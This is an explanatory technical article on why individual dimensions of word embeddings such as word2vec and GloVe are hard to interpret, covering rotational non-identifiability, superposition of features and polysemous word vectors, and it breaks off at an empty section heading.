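# Why the dimensions of word embeddings are hard to interpret, and what has been done about it

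## Word vectors, and what it would mean to read one

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of real numbers that represents a word. A program learns the list from a large body of text, based on which other words tend to appear nearby, so words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The list usually has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, very often 300. Each position in the list is a dimension (or axis, or coordinate), so a vector of 300 numbers marks a point in a 300-dimensional space. Search and text classification rely on such vectors, and language models are built on the same idea. People still use the simplest kind, which has one fixed vector per word. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new sets of English vectors with vocabularies of 1.2 million words and more, partly because the popular 2014 set had no vector for "covid".

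A person who reads one of these lists learns almost nothing from it, because the numbers have no labels. For example, the 17th number for "pear" might be −0.08.

Early vectors of word meaning had dimensions that people could read. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, trace the idea of representing meaning as a vector partly to the psychologist Charles Osgood. In 1957, he and his colleagues described the emotional side of words on three scales: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). "Heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6 on such scales, which anyone can read as unpleasant, fairly intense and not much in control. But words with very different meanings can be close together, as "courageous" (8.0, 5.5 and 7.4) and "music" (7.7, 5.6 and 6.5) are. Three scales leave out most of what a word means,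 and someone has to collect the ratings.

### Counting neighbours

The other root of the idea is the distributional hypothesis, which does not rely on ratings. In the 1950s, the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi has leaves and is sauteed with garlic and served over rice, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green like spinach or chard.

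A computer can make a crude version of the same guess by counting. Take a window of, say, four words on either side of each occurrence of a word, and record in a large table how often every other word falls inside it. Each row of the table is then a vector for one word, and each column belongs to one context word. Here is a corner of such a table, with counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

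| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

To compare two rows, the standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, because otherwise frequent words, which have large counts everywhere, would look similar to everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With these three columns, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

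Raw counts give too much weight to words that are common everywhere, so researchers usually reweight the table. A popular choice is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(w,c)=\max\left(\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)},\;0\right)$$

The textbook's appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, works through an example with the four words above, plus "result" and "sugar" as extra columns, as if the language had no other words. "Information" and "data" occur together nine times as often as "cherry" and "pie", but both are so common here that chance predicts nearly all of their co-occurrences, and their score is only 0.09. "Cherry" and "pie" score 4.38, which means they occur together about 21 times as often as chance predicts. The formula replaces negative scores with zero because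 they are hard to trust. If two words each make up a millionth of the text, chance predicts a joint probability of one in a trillion, and showing that a pair falls below that would take an enormous corpus. A known fault of the measure is that very rare words tend to get very high scores. A common fix is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75 before turning them into probabilities.

Each coordinate in such a table is labeled with a word, such as "pie", that tells us what the coordinate represents. But each vector has as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 10,000 to 50,000 words produces very long vectors in which nearly every number is zero.

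### Shorter vectors, and the loss of the labels

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the classic way to shorten them. It rewrites the table $X$ as a product of three matrices, $X = USV^{T}$, with new dimensions ordered by how much of the table's variation each accounts for. Keeping only the first 300 columns of $U$ gives every word 300 numbers. This largely merges columns of $X$ with similar patterns, such as those for two synonyms, and removes much of the noise.

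What happens to the labels is visible in the algebra. The coordinate of word $w$ on new dimension $j$ is

$$U_{wj}=\frac{1}{s_j}\sum_c X_{wc}V_{cj}$$

where $s_j$ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all the old columns $c$. Each new dimension is therefore a weighted mixture of every context word in the table, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. "Pie" was a name for a column. A blend of pie, government, garlic and tens of thousands of other words does not have one.

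Newer methods skip the table, or seem to. The best known is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced at Google. Its skip-gram version starts with random vectors, two for each word: one for its role as the word in the middle of the window and one for its role as a neighbour. It then moves through the text. On meeting "apricot jam", it nudges the vector $w$ of "apricot" and the neighbour vector $c$ of "jam" so that their dot product rises, and it also draws a few random words, such as "matrix" or "Tolstoy", and pushes their neighbour vectors $n_i$ away from "apricot". This shortcut, negative sampling, comes from a second paper of the same year, by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each true pair the program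 tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\log\sigma(c\cdot w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-n_i\cdot w)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability, and $k$ is the number of random words, between 2 and 20 depending on the size of the corpus. After training, people usually keep only the middle-word vectors or add each word's two vectors together.

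GloVe, by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, goes back to the full table of counts. Its starting point is that ratios of probabilities carry meaning better than the probabilities do. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while "water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96), which do not separate the two, come out close to 1. Ratios become differences once one takes logarithms, and vectors are good at differences. So GloVe looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts, by minimising

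$$J=\sum_{i,j}f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$, the $b$ terms absorb how common each word is, and $f$ keeps very rare and very frequent pairs from dominating.

These methods are more alike than they look. Jurafsky and Martin, citing Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, note that word2vec in effect fits a function of a count table with a PPMI-like weighting. The formulas for both word2vec and GloVe use coordinates only within dot products, so they leave the choice of axes open.

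### Codes, dimensions and directions

A word vector is easy to read if each word in the vocabulary has its own position. With 50,000 words, "pear" is a single 1 among 49,999 zeros. This is a local code, with one unit per meaning. Much language software before word2vec treated words this way, as entries in a numbered list. The drawback is that the dot product of any two different words' vectors is zero, so "pear" is no closer to "plum" than to "parliament". A distributed representation spreads each meaning over many dimensions and uses each dimension for many meanings. Count vectors fall somewhere in between, because their coordinates are named but each word uses many of them.

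In practice, dense, distributed vectors became the standard. Jurafsky and Martin write that dense vectors work better than long sparse ones in every language-processing task, and that nobody completely understands why. They suggest two possible reasons. One is that a classifier that takes in 300 numbers per word has far fewer weights to learn than one that takes in 50,000, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. The other is that a count table treats "car" and "automobile" as separate, unrelated columns, so a word that often occurs near one can look unlike a word that often occurs near the other. Compression merges such columns, which is also why the resulting columns no longer have names.

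The compressed space still represents meaning, but in directions rather than in individual dimensions. A dimension is one of the axes on which the numbers are recorded, while a direction is any line through the space, usually a weighted mix of many dimensions. For example, a map of animals might give each animal two coordinates, with size increasing towards the north-east and tameness towards the north-west. A horse, large and tame, lies far to the north, and a mosquito, tiny and wild, lies at the origin. Both have an east-west coordinate of zero. That coordinate measures size minus tameness, which is not a property people normally use to describe animals, and neither size nor tameness can be read from it alone. Such a dimension is entangled, meaning that its value depends on several unrelated properties at once. The distances on the map are still right, and a reader who looks along the north-east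 diagonal can read off size exactly.

Word vectors contain useful directions. Mikolov and colleagues report that "Madrid" − "Spain" + "France" lies closer to "Paris" than to any other word, so the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same each time, and it runs across many coordinates. The search excludes the three words in the question, which makes the correct answer easier to find. Even so, on a test of 19,544 such analogies, using 300-dimensional vectors trained on six billion words, Pennington and colleagues measured 71.7% correct for GloVe, 69.1% for skip-gram and 60.1% for an SVD of the logarithms of the counts. Accuracy on the same test rises with the number of dimensions, from 45.5% at 50 to 71.8% at 300 in the 2024 GloVe vectors of Carlson and colleagues.

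All the vectors so far are static embeddings, meaning that each word has one vector, which is the same in every sentence. "Mouse" has a single vector for the rodent and the computer device. A language model such as Google's BERT computes contextual embeddings, which are vectors for a word or word fragment (a token) in a particular sentence. "Mouse" therefore gets a different vector near "cheese" than near "keyboard".

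A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or longer text. The simplest way to make one is to average the word vectors, $d=(w_1+\dots+w_k)/k$, as an earlier draft of the textbook chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* does for documents. The average ignores word order, and averaging the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" cannot recover the meaning of "Air Canada", the airline.

### The case of the pear

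Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, give a clear example of the difficulty. They built SVD vectors from a very large collection of web pages, using both the grammatical relations between words and the documents in which words occur. The nearest neighbours of "pear" by cosine were "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon", all very good matches.

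Then they looked up the dimension on which "pear" has its largest weight. The words at its positive end were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and those at its negative end were "sound", "need", "s", "species" and "award". These words don't suggest a fruit or any other single topic. They found similar mixtures when they drew five dimensions at random from the 300-dimensional version and listed the top words of each. One list began "well, long, if, year, watch" and another "plan, engine, e, rock, very".

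So the distances make sense even though the coordinates do not, the reverse of what Osgood's scales gave. This is possible because the cosine between two such vectors adds up 300 products. If a vector has length 1, the squares of its 300 coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.06 in magnitude. Murphy and colleagues describe "pear" as small positive and negative values on several hundred dimensions, and the same dimensions are used for living things, abstract nouns and function words. The similarity between "pear" and "plum" can come from hundreds of slight agreements, none of which means much alone.

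Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a reader wants from the vector. They might want a name for each dimension, such as "valence" or "pie", or a short list of properties for each word. When psychologists ask people to describe a concrete concept, the pooled answers usually come to some 10 to 20 properties. Murphy and colleagues argue that a plausible model of word meaning should likewise give each word a few positive facts, drawn from a large stock. People do not seem to store the fact that dogs lack wheels. A dense vector for "pear" has a value on every dimension, relevant or not, and sparse vectors are one attempt to change that. Having named dimensions does not guarantee a short list, since every coordinate of a count vector has a name but a reader still has to go through hundreds or thousands of them for each word.

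A reader might want neither and ask only why two words count as similar. The numerator of the cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it shows how much each dimension contributes. For "digital" and "information" in the table of counts, the sum is about 12.25 million. "Data" contributes 55% of it and "computer" 45%, while the term for "pie" is only 25. This explanation is complete and sensible. The same sum exists for "pear" and "plum" in the SVD space, but its largest term may come from the dimension "action, records, government", which does not sensibly explain why two fruits are alike.

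## Why training leaves the axes arbitrary

Word2vec and GloVe use coordinates only inside dot products, so for any set of trained vectors, infinitely many other sets, with different numbers in every position, fit the text exactly as well. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. The most basic reason the 17th number in a word vector tends to mean nothing is that the training objective does not determine where the 17th axis points.

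### One product, many pairs of factors

The word vectors form the columns of a matrix $V$, which has one row per dimension. The neighbour vectors, also called context vectors, form the rows of a second matrix, $U$. ($U$ and $V$ have different meanings in the SVD formula above.) The product $UV$ contains the dot product of every context vector with every word vector.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the classic use of SVD on a table of word counts $X$, finds the $U$ and $V$ that minimise $\|X-UV\|$. GloVe compares each entry of $UV$, plus its $b$ terms, with the logarithm of a count. Word2vec feeds each entry of $UV$ into the function $\sigma$. The three objectives differ, but all of them depend on $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV$.

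Now take any $d \times d$ matrix $C$ that has an inverse, which means any linear change of coordinates that one can undo. Replace $V$ with $CV$ and $U$ with $UC^{-1}$. Then

$$(UC^{-1})(CV)=U(C^{-1}C)V=UV$$

Every word vector $v$ has become $Cv$, but the product is the same, so the value of the objective is the same. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) makes this argument for all three methods. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) had already proved it for skip-gram. The proof needs no assumption about the text, the number of dimensions or the quality of the fit, so it also holds for half-trained vectors.

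### The table behind word2vec

This is hardly surprising for LSA, which starts from a table and factors it into two smaller ones. Word2vec never builds a table, but in effect it factors one too. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) identifies that table.

Their derivation looks at one word $w$ and one neighbour $c$ at a time. Suppose the pair occurs $n_{wc}$ times among the $N$ pairs in the corpus, while the word and the neighbour occur $n_w$ and $n_c$ times. With $k$ random neighbours for every true one, the pair will also turn up by chance as a negative example, about $k\,n_w n_c/N$ times. If $x$ is the dot product $w\cdot c$, the pair contributes this much to the total that word2vec tries to make large:

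$$n_{wc}\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{n_w n_c}{N}\log\sigma(-x)$$

The first term favours a large $x$ and the second a small one. They balance where the derivative is zero:

$$n_{wc}\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{n_w n_c}{N}\,\sigma(x)$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, the solution is

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{n_{wc}\,N}{n_w\,n_c}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

So the best dot product for a pair of words is their pointwise mutual information, without the cut-off at zero, minus $\log k$. In the toy language above, "cherry" and "pie" occur together about 21 times as often as chance predicts, so with $k=5$ their best dot product is $\log 21-\log 5$, or about 1.4 in natural logarithms.

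This solution assumes that every dot product can take its best value regardless of the others, which requires very many dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out that real models never meet this condition. Levy and Goldberg found that skip-gram, trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and $k=1$, fell short of the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and 7.4% at 1,000.

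When an exact fit is impossible, the result depends on how a method weights errors. Word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs, while plain SVD weights every cell of the table equally. In an experiment by Karkada and colleagues with 200 dimensions, accuracy on analogy questions was 8.4% for an SVD of the PMI table and 68.0% for word2vec, so the two methods are not equivalent. But the coordinates can still be changed without affecting the fit, because even an imperfect fit depends only on the dot products.

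### Turning and stretching

Suppose three words have vectors in two dimensions. The first axis measures how much a word has to do with animals, and the second how much it has to do with vehicles. "Cat" is at (1, 0), "car" at (0, 1) and "jaguar", which can mean an animal or a car, at (1, 1). The context vector of "park" is (2, 2), since people park cars and visit wildlife parks. The table shows what happens if we rotate all the vectors by 45 degrees, or if we double the first coordinate of each word vector and halve that of the context vector.

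| | Original | Turned by 45° | First axis stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 0) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| jaguar | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (2, 1) |
| park (context vector) | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) | (1, 2) |
| dot products of "park" with cat, car, jaguar | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4 |
| cosine of jaguar and cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| cosine of jaguar and car | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

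The fit is the same in all three columns. The rotation leaves all the similarities unchanged, but each axis now mixes two properties, as on the map of animals. The first axis measures animal minus vehicle, and the second measures animal plus vehicle.

The stretch, by contrast, leaves both axes readable, but "jaguar", which was equally close to "cat" and "car", is now twice as close to "cat" as to "car". Mu and colleagues give a more drastic example, in which a change of coordinates makes two perpendicular vectors almost parallel, raising their cosine from 0 to 0.99 without changing the value of the training objective.

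How much freedom is there? An invertible matrix has $d^2$ free entries, which is 90,000 for 300 dimensions. Cosines do not change under a rotation (or a mirror image), or if all the vectors grow by the same factor. A rotation has one free angle for each pair of axes, so $d(d-1)/2$ in total, or 44,850. Uniform scaling adds one more. Carrington and colleagues subtract these from the total:

$$d^2-\frac{d(d-1)}{2}-1=\frac{d(d+1)}{2}-1$$

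With 300 dimensions, one can vary 45,149 numbers to change the similarities between words without changing the fit.

The 44,850 angles matter more to someone who wants to interpret the axes. Rotating the space leaves every cosine unchanged, so a high score on a test based on cosines is no evidence that the coordinates are readable. Suppose the space contained 300 readable directions at right angles to each other, and the recorded axes lay at a random angle to them. Each coordinate would then mix all 300 properties, with typical weights of about 0.06. The readable directions would still be there, and several methods look for a rotation after training that makes the axes easier to interpret.

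### Equal fits, unequal scores

Researchers often compare sets of word vectors on similarity tests such as WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, for which people rated how similar the words in each pair are. A set's score is the correlation between those ratings and the cosines between the paired words' vectors. Carrington and colleagues examined how much this score can vary among sets that fit the training data equally well.

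Researchers multiplied published 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe and word2vec by random matrices, 1,000 of each type. Some matrices stretched each axis separately, and others also mixed the axes. The scores of the transformed vectors varied widely. The original GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range, but some of the transformed versions scored higher.

They also tried two deliberate choices. One was a constraint, $VV^{T}=I$, which gives every axis the same total of squares over the vocabulary and makes the axes uncorrelated. This leaves only rotations free. The other was a computer search for the 300 stretching factors that gave the highest score. These are the rank correlations:

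| Test and vectors | Original | With the constraint | Best stretch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, GloVe | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| WordSim-353, word2vec | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| SimLex-999, GloVe | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| SimLex-999, word2vec | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The last column is the weaker evidence, though its results look dramatic. Fitting 300 factors to 353 word pairs and then scoring the same pairs would inflate the scores of almost any vectors, and Carrington and colleagues warn that practical use would require cross-validation. The constraint, by contrast, is not tuned to the test. On WordSim-353 it cuts word2vec's lead over GloVe from 0.099 to 0.004, so a researcher who had started from the constrained vectors would have judged the two about equal.

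If SVD gives $X\approx A\Sigma B^{T}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, then the context matrix $A\Sigma^{\alpha}$ and the word matrix $\Sigma^{1-\alpha}B^{T}$ have the same product for every $\alpha$. For years, researchers tuned $\alpha$ to get better test scores. Levy and Goldberg used $\alpha=1/2$, which splits the singular values evenly between the two matrices, because it worked much better in practice, and wrote that the theoretical reason was unclear. Carrington and colleagues point out that tuning $\alpha$ explores only a single curve through the enormous set of factorizations with the same product. When they replaced the singular values with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or with random numbers, the results were about as good.

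### What narrows the choice

So far the argument concerns only the objective as written. Actual training has other ingredients, and several of them limit the stretches.

A penalty on large weights removes the freedom to stretch the axes. Mu and colleagues subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|U\|^2+\|V\|^2)$ from the skip-gram objective, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Doubling an axis for the words and halving it for the contexts multiplies the words' squares on that axis by four and divides the contexts' squares by four. The total is smallest at one particular stretch, where words and contexts contribute equally. A rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, and Mu and colleagues proved that rotations are the only freedom left in the penalised solution.

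With the penalty, accuracy on analogy questions rose from 67.7% to 69.1% at 300 dimensions, and from 66.2% to 68.2% at 1,000. The paper attributes this to removing the ambiguity. But the penalty also shrinks the dot products, so the gain could instead come from a change in how the model fits the data.

Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, computed the whole range of vectors that are plausible given the data, rather than a single best set. In a small simulation with two dimensions and ten words, the leftover rotations spread the plausible positions of the first word into a ring around the origin, because every orientation is equally good. The average of a ring is its centre, so the average vector is zero and carries no information about the word.

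Small starting values have much the same effect as a penalty. If plain gradient descent takes very small steps, $U^{T}U$ and $VV^{T}$ change by equal amounts, so their difference stays close to zero, where it started. A stretch would upset this balance, but a rotation would not. Karkada and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a simplified word2vec, in which each word has the same vector in both roles and the loss is a simpler function of the dot products. When training starts from tiny random values, the corpus statistics and the settings determine the final vectors except for a rotation.

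Carrington and colleagues thought that different runs of GloVe probably reach different solutions. If the runs start from small values and reach the same product, their solutions should differ mostly by a rotation.

Adding each word's two vectors together, as GloVe does, also reduces the effect of stretching an axis. Suppose a word has the value 1 on some axis in both vectors. Doubling one value and halving the other changes their sum from 2 to 2.5, so the sum is stretched by a factor of only 1.25. A rotation turns both vectors the same way, so it rotates their sum in full. Carrington and colleagues object that the summed vectors are generally not a solution of GloVe's own objective. They suggest looking for the $C$ that makes the two sets of vectors identical, which keeps them a solution.

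Rotational ambiguity is harder to remove. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting vectors rotates the vectors at every later step in the same way. An optimiser that gives each coordinate its own step size breaks this symmetry, because the step sizes are tied to particular axes. AdaGrad, which Pennington and colleagues used to train GloVe, is one such optimiser, and others are standard for transformers. These optimisers can make some orientations more likely than others, but they set the step sizes from past gradients, not from what an axis means.

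### Unique axes and meaningful ones

Carrington and colleagues list conditions that remove the rotations as well. Besides $VV^{T}=I$, the columns of $U$ must be at right angles, be in descending order of size, and each have a positive first non-zero entry. This is essentially how SVD chooses its axes, taking the direction of greatest variation first. Unless there are exact ties, two people who run SVD on the same table get the same axes, up to a change of sign.

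The axes an SVD produces can still be uninterpretable. One of them was the dimension that grouped "action", "records" and "government" and had the largest weight for "pear", and people have trouble picking out a word that doesn't belong when it is mixed in with the top words of such dimensions.

"Cat", "car" and "jaguar" show how this can happen. On the original animal and vehicle axes, the three words' squared coordinates add up to 2 and 2. On the diagonal axes, they add up to 3 for the sum and 1 for the difference. SVD maximizes this total, so it produces the diagonal axes. Without "jaguar", the two directions would tie, so a single ambiguous word is enough to make the diagonal axes the unique answer.

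The directions along which word vectors vary most sometimes have a recognizable meaning. Karkada and colleagues found the words closest to each main direction of variation in word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. For the first direction they were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". The second had "government", "council" and "national", and the third "adjacent", "located" and "built". These match biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. The words for the hundredth direction, which included "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", have no obvious common subject.

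Even an early SVD axis can change its meaning from word to word. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies models that learn to predict the next word, and includes an example built from a small artificial set of sentences about organisms. The first axis separated animals from plants. The second separated mammals from other animals, but among the plant descriptions it contrasted growing roots with reproducing by pollen, so a reader has to check the first axis to interpret a value on the second. Zhao and Thrampoulidis look for meaning in combinations of plus and minus signs across several axes. A trained model's own coordinates may not line up with these axes, because the formula for its vectors contains an arbitrary rotation.

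Axes can be unique and have names and still be arbitrary. Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove all the freedom by fixing the context vectors of $d$ chosen words in advance. They prove that fixing these vectors, which can form any invertible matrix, leaves only one solution and does not worsen the fit. In their experiments, they used values from an earlier round of training, and the choice of words made no difference.

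But suppose the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the first chosen word is "pie". The context vector of "pie" is then a 1 followed by zeros, so the first coordinate of every word is its dot product with "pie", which roughly measures how strongly the two words are associated. With 300 chosen words, this is a version of the old count table with only 300 columns, each named after a word. Choosing a different 300 words would change the column names and the cosines, and the training objective provides no reason to prefer one set to the other.

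## Why many meanings must share a few hundred dimensions

Even if training aligned each axis with one nameable property, a 300-dimensional vector would cover only 300 properties. Far more than 300 properties distinguish the words of a language, such as being a fruit, being French, being in the past tense or having to do with cricket. Rotating the axes doesn't make room for the rest, because there are still only 300 axes.

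Researchers use the word "feature" for any property that a vector might record. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

### Nearly right angles

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, it has room for an enormous number of them.

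Draw $m$ directions at random. The cosine between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.06 for 300 dimensions, and the probability that it is larger than some limit $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than $m^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If that is no more than 1, at least one possible draw has no such pair at all. This is the case for every $m$ up to

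$$m=e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

With a limit of 0.4, which allows angles between 66 and 114 degrees, 300 dimensions have room for at least 160,000 directions. With a limit of 0.3, the formula guarantees only about 850 directions in 300 dimensions but about 730,000 in 600, because doubling $d$ squares $m$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this exponential growth as one reason to think that neural networks could store more features than they have dimensions.

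The simplest way to read a feature from a vector is to take the dot product with the feature's direction. The result also includes a little of every other feature that is present and not exactly at right angles, an error called interference. If $k$ features are present at once, each with a value of at most 1, the errors can add up to $k\varepsilon$. To keep the total below $\delta$, the overlaps must stay below $\delta/k$, and substituting this into the formula gives $d=4k^2\ln m/\delta^2$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that this growth, with the square of $k$ but only the logarithm of $m$, is nearly the best possible when features are read by dot product. A non-linear method of reading needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions.

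So there can be a huge number of features as long as each word uses only a few of them. But to guarantee that every error stays below 0.5 when each word uses five of 100,000 features, this construction needs about 4,600 dimensions. Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. With random directions in 300 dimensions, four other features would usually shift a reading by only about 0.12.

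### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table lists the dot products when some of the features are on, each with a value of 1.

| Features on | Vector | Readings for A, B, C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
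| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is on, its reading is correct, but the other two are −0.5 when they should be 0. Setting negative readings to zero corrects both errors. When two features are on, the corrected readings identify the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are on, the vector is the same as when none are.

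No choice of axes gives each of the three features its own axis. An axis is free of a feature only if it is at right angles to the feature's direction, and no line in the plane is at right angles to two of these three directions. Every possible axis therefore mixes at least two features. Turning the axes by 45 degrees separates size from tameness on the map of animals in the first section, but no rotation separates these three features, even though each one's direction is readable.

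### Several senses in one vector

Words with several meanings are a natural place to look for this kind of sharing. A static embedding has one vector for "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or something one does to a shoelace. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how that vector relates to the vectors the separate senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence by hand. Their answer is that it is close to a weighted sum:

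$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3v_{\text{tie3}}+\dots$$

where each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

It is not obvious that the vector for a word with several senses should be an average of the vectors for those senses. The co-occurrence counts for "tie" are the sums of the counts for its senses, but word2vec and GloVe fit logarithms of counts, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a word has two equally common senses, and a neighbour appears ten times as often as chance near one sense and a tenth as often as chance near the other. The average of the two logarithms is 0. For the word as a whole, the neighbour appears 5.05 times as often as chance, and the logarithm is $\ln 5.05$, or 1.62.

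Arora and colleagues derive the weighted sum from a model of how text is generated. At each point in a text, a hidden vector $c$ represents what the text is about, which they call the discourse. Given $c$, each word $w$ in a short window appears with a probability proportional to $e^{c\cdot v_w}$, so words whose vectors point the same way as $c$ are likely. From this they prove that one can recover the vector of $w$ by averaging the word vectors in each window that contains $w$, averaging the results over all those windows, and applying a matrix that is the same for every word. The weighted sum follows because the average over all the windows of "tie" combines the average over its clothing windows with the average over its match windows, weighted by the number of windows of each kind.

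They used Wikipedia to test whether a word's vector can be recovered from the words that appear around it. They fitted the matrix on two-thirds of the words and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix.

The researchers tested the weighted sum directly by making up words whose senses they knew. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word with a single invented one, and trained vectors for the invented words. With 1,000 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. They also tested real ambiguous words, building sense vectors from dictionary definitions and examples and measuring the cosine between each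 word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors. The cosines were 0.72 to 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others, but real word vectors have common components, so the fair baseline is probably somewhat higher.

The model is less certain than these results. It extends an earlier model from the same group, and Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) found in *What the Vec?* that several of the earlier model's assumptions fail in practice, including the assumption that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. The invented-word test does not depend on these assumptions, because it compares trained vectors with a simple sum.

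Knowing that "tie" is a weighted sum does not reveal the parts, because one can write any vector as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making words share their parts. The clothing sense of "tie" should use the same direction as "blouse" and "trousers". They looked for one shared stock of $m$ directions, $A_1$ to $A_m$, whose weighted sums come close to every word's vector:

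$$v_w\approx\alpha_{w,1}A_1+\alpha_{w,2}A_2+\dots+\alpha_{w,m}A_m$$

Each word may use at most five of the directions, so its other weights are zero, and the search makes the squared errors as small as it can. This is sparse coding, and they call the directions atoms of discourse. About 2,000 atoms worked best for their 300-dimensional vectors. The five atoms for "tie" had these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
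- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

Arora and colleagues' method split "spring" into five atoms, which relate to the beginnings of periods, car suspension, flowers, creeks and weather. The weather atom is a mistake, and they say the method often gets the last atom or two wrong. About 100 atoms had no apparent meaning.

Two thousand directions in 300 dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can still be well separated. Arora and colleagues observed that two discourse directions look quite different to people once their cosine is below 0.5. By the counting argument, 300 dimensions can hold at least 139 million directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.5.

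A test called a police lineup compared the method with human judgment. It used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. For "bat", one description was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program received a word and 20 descriptions, some of them true senses of the word and the rest taken from other words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well, and native speakers did better. The score does not measure the atoms alone, because the program also used the word's full vector. Dictionaries distinguish far more than 2,000 senses, so the atoms are too coarse for the task.

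### When a network shares its dimensions

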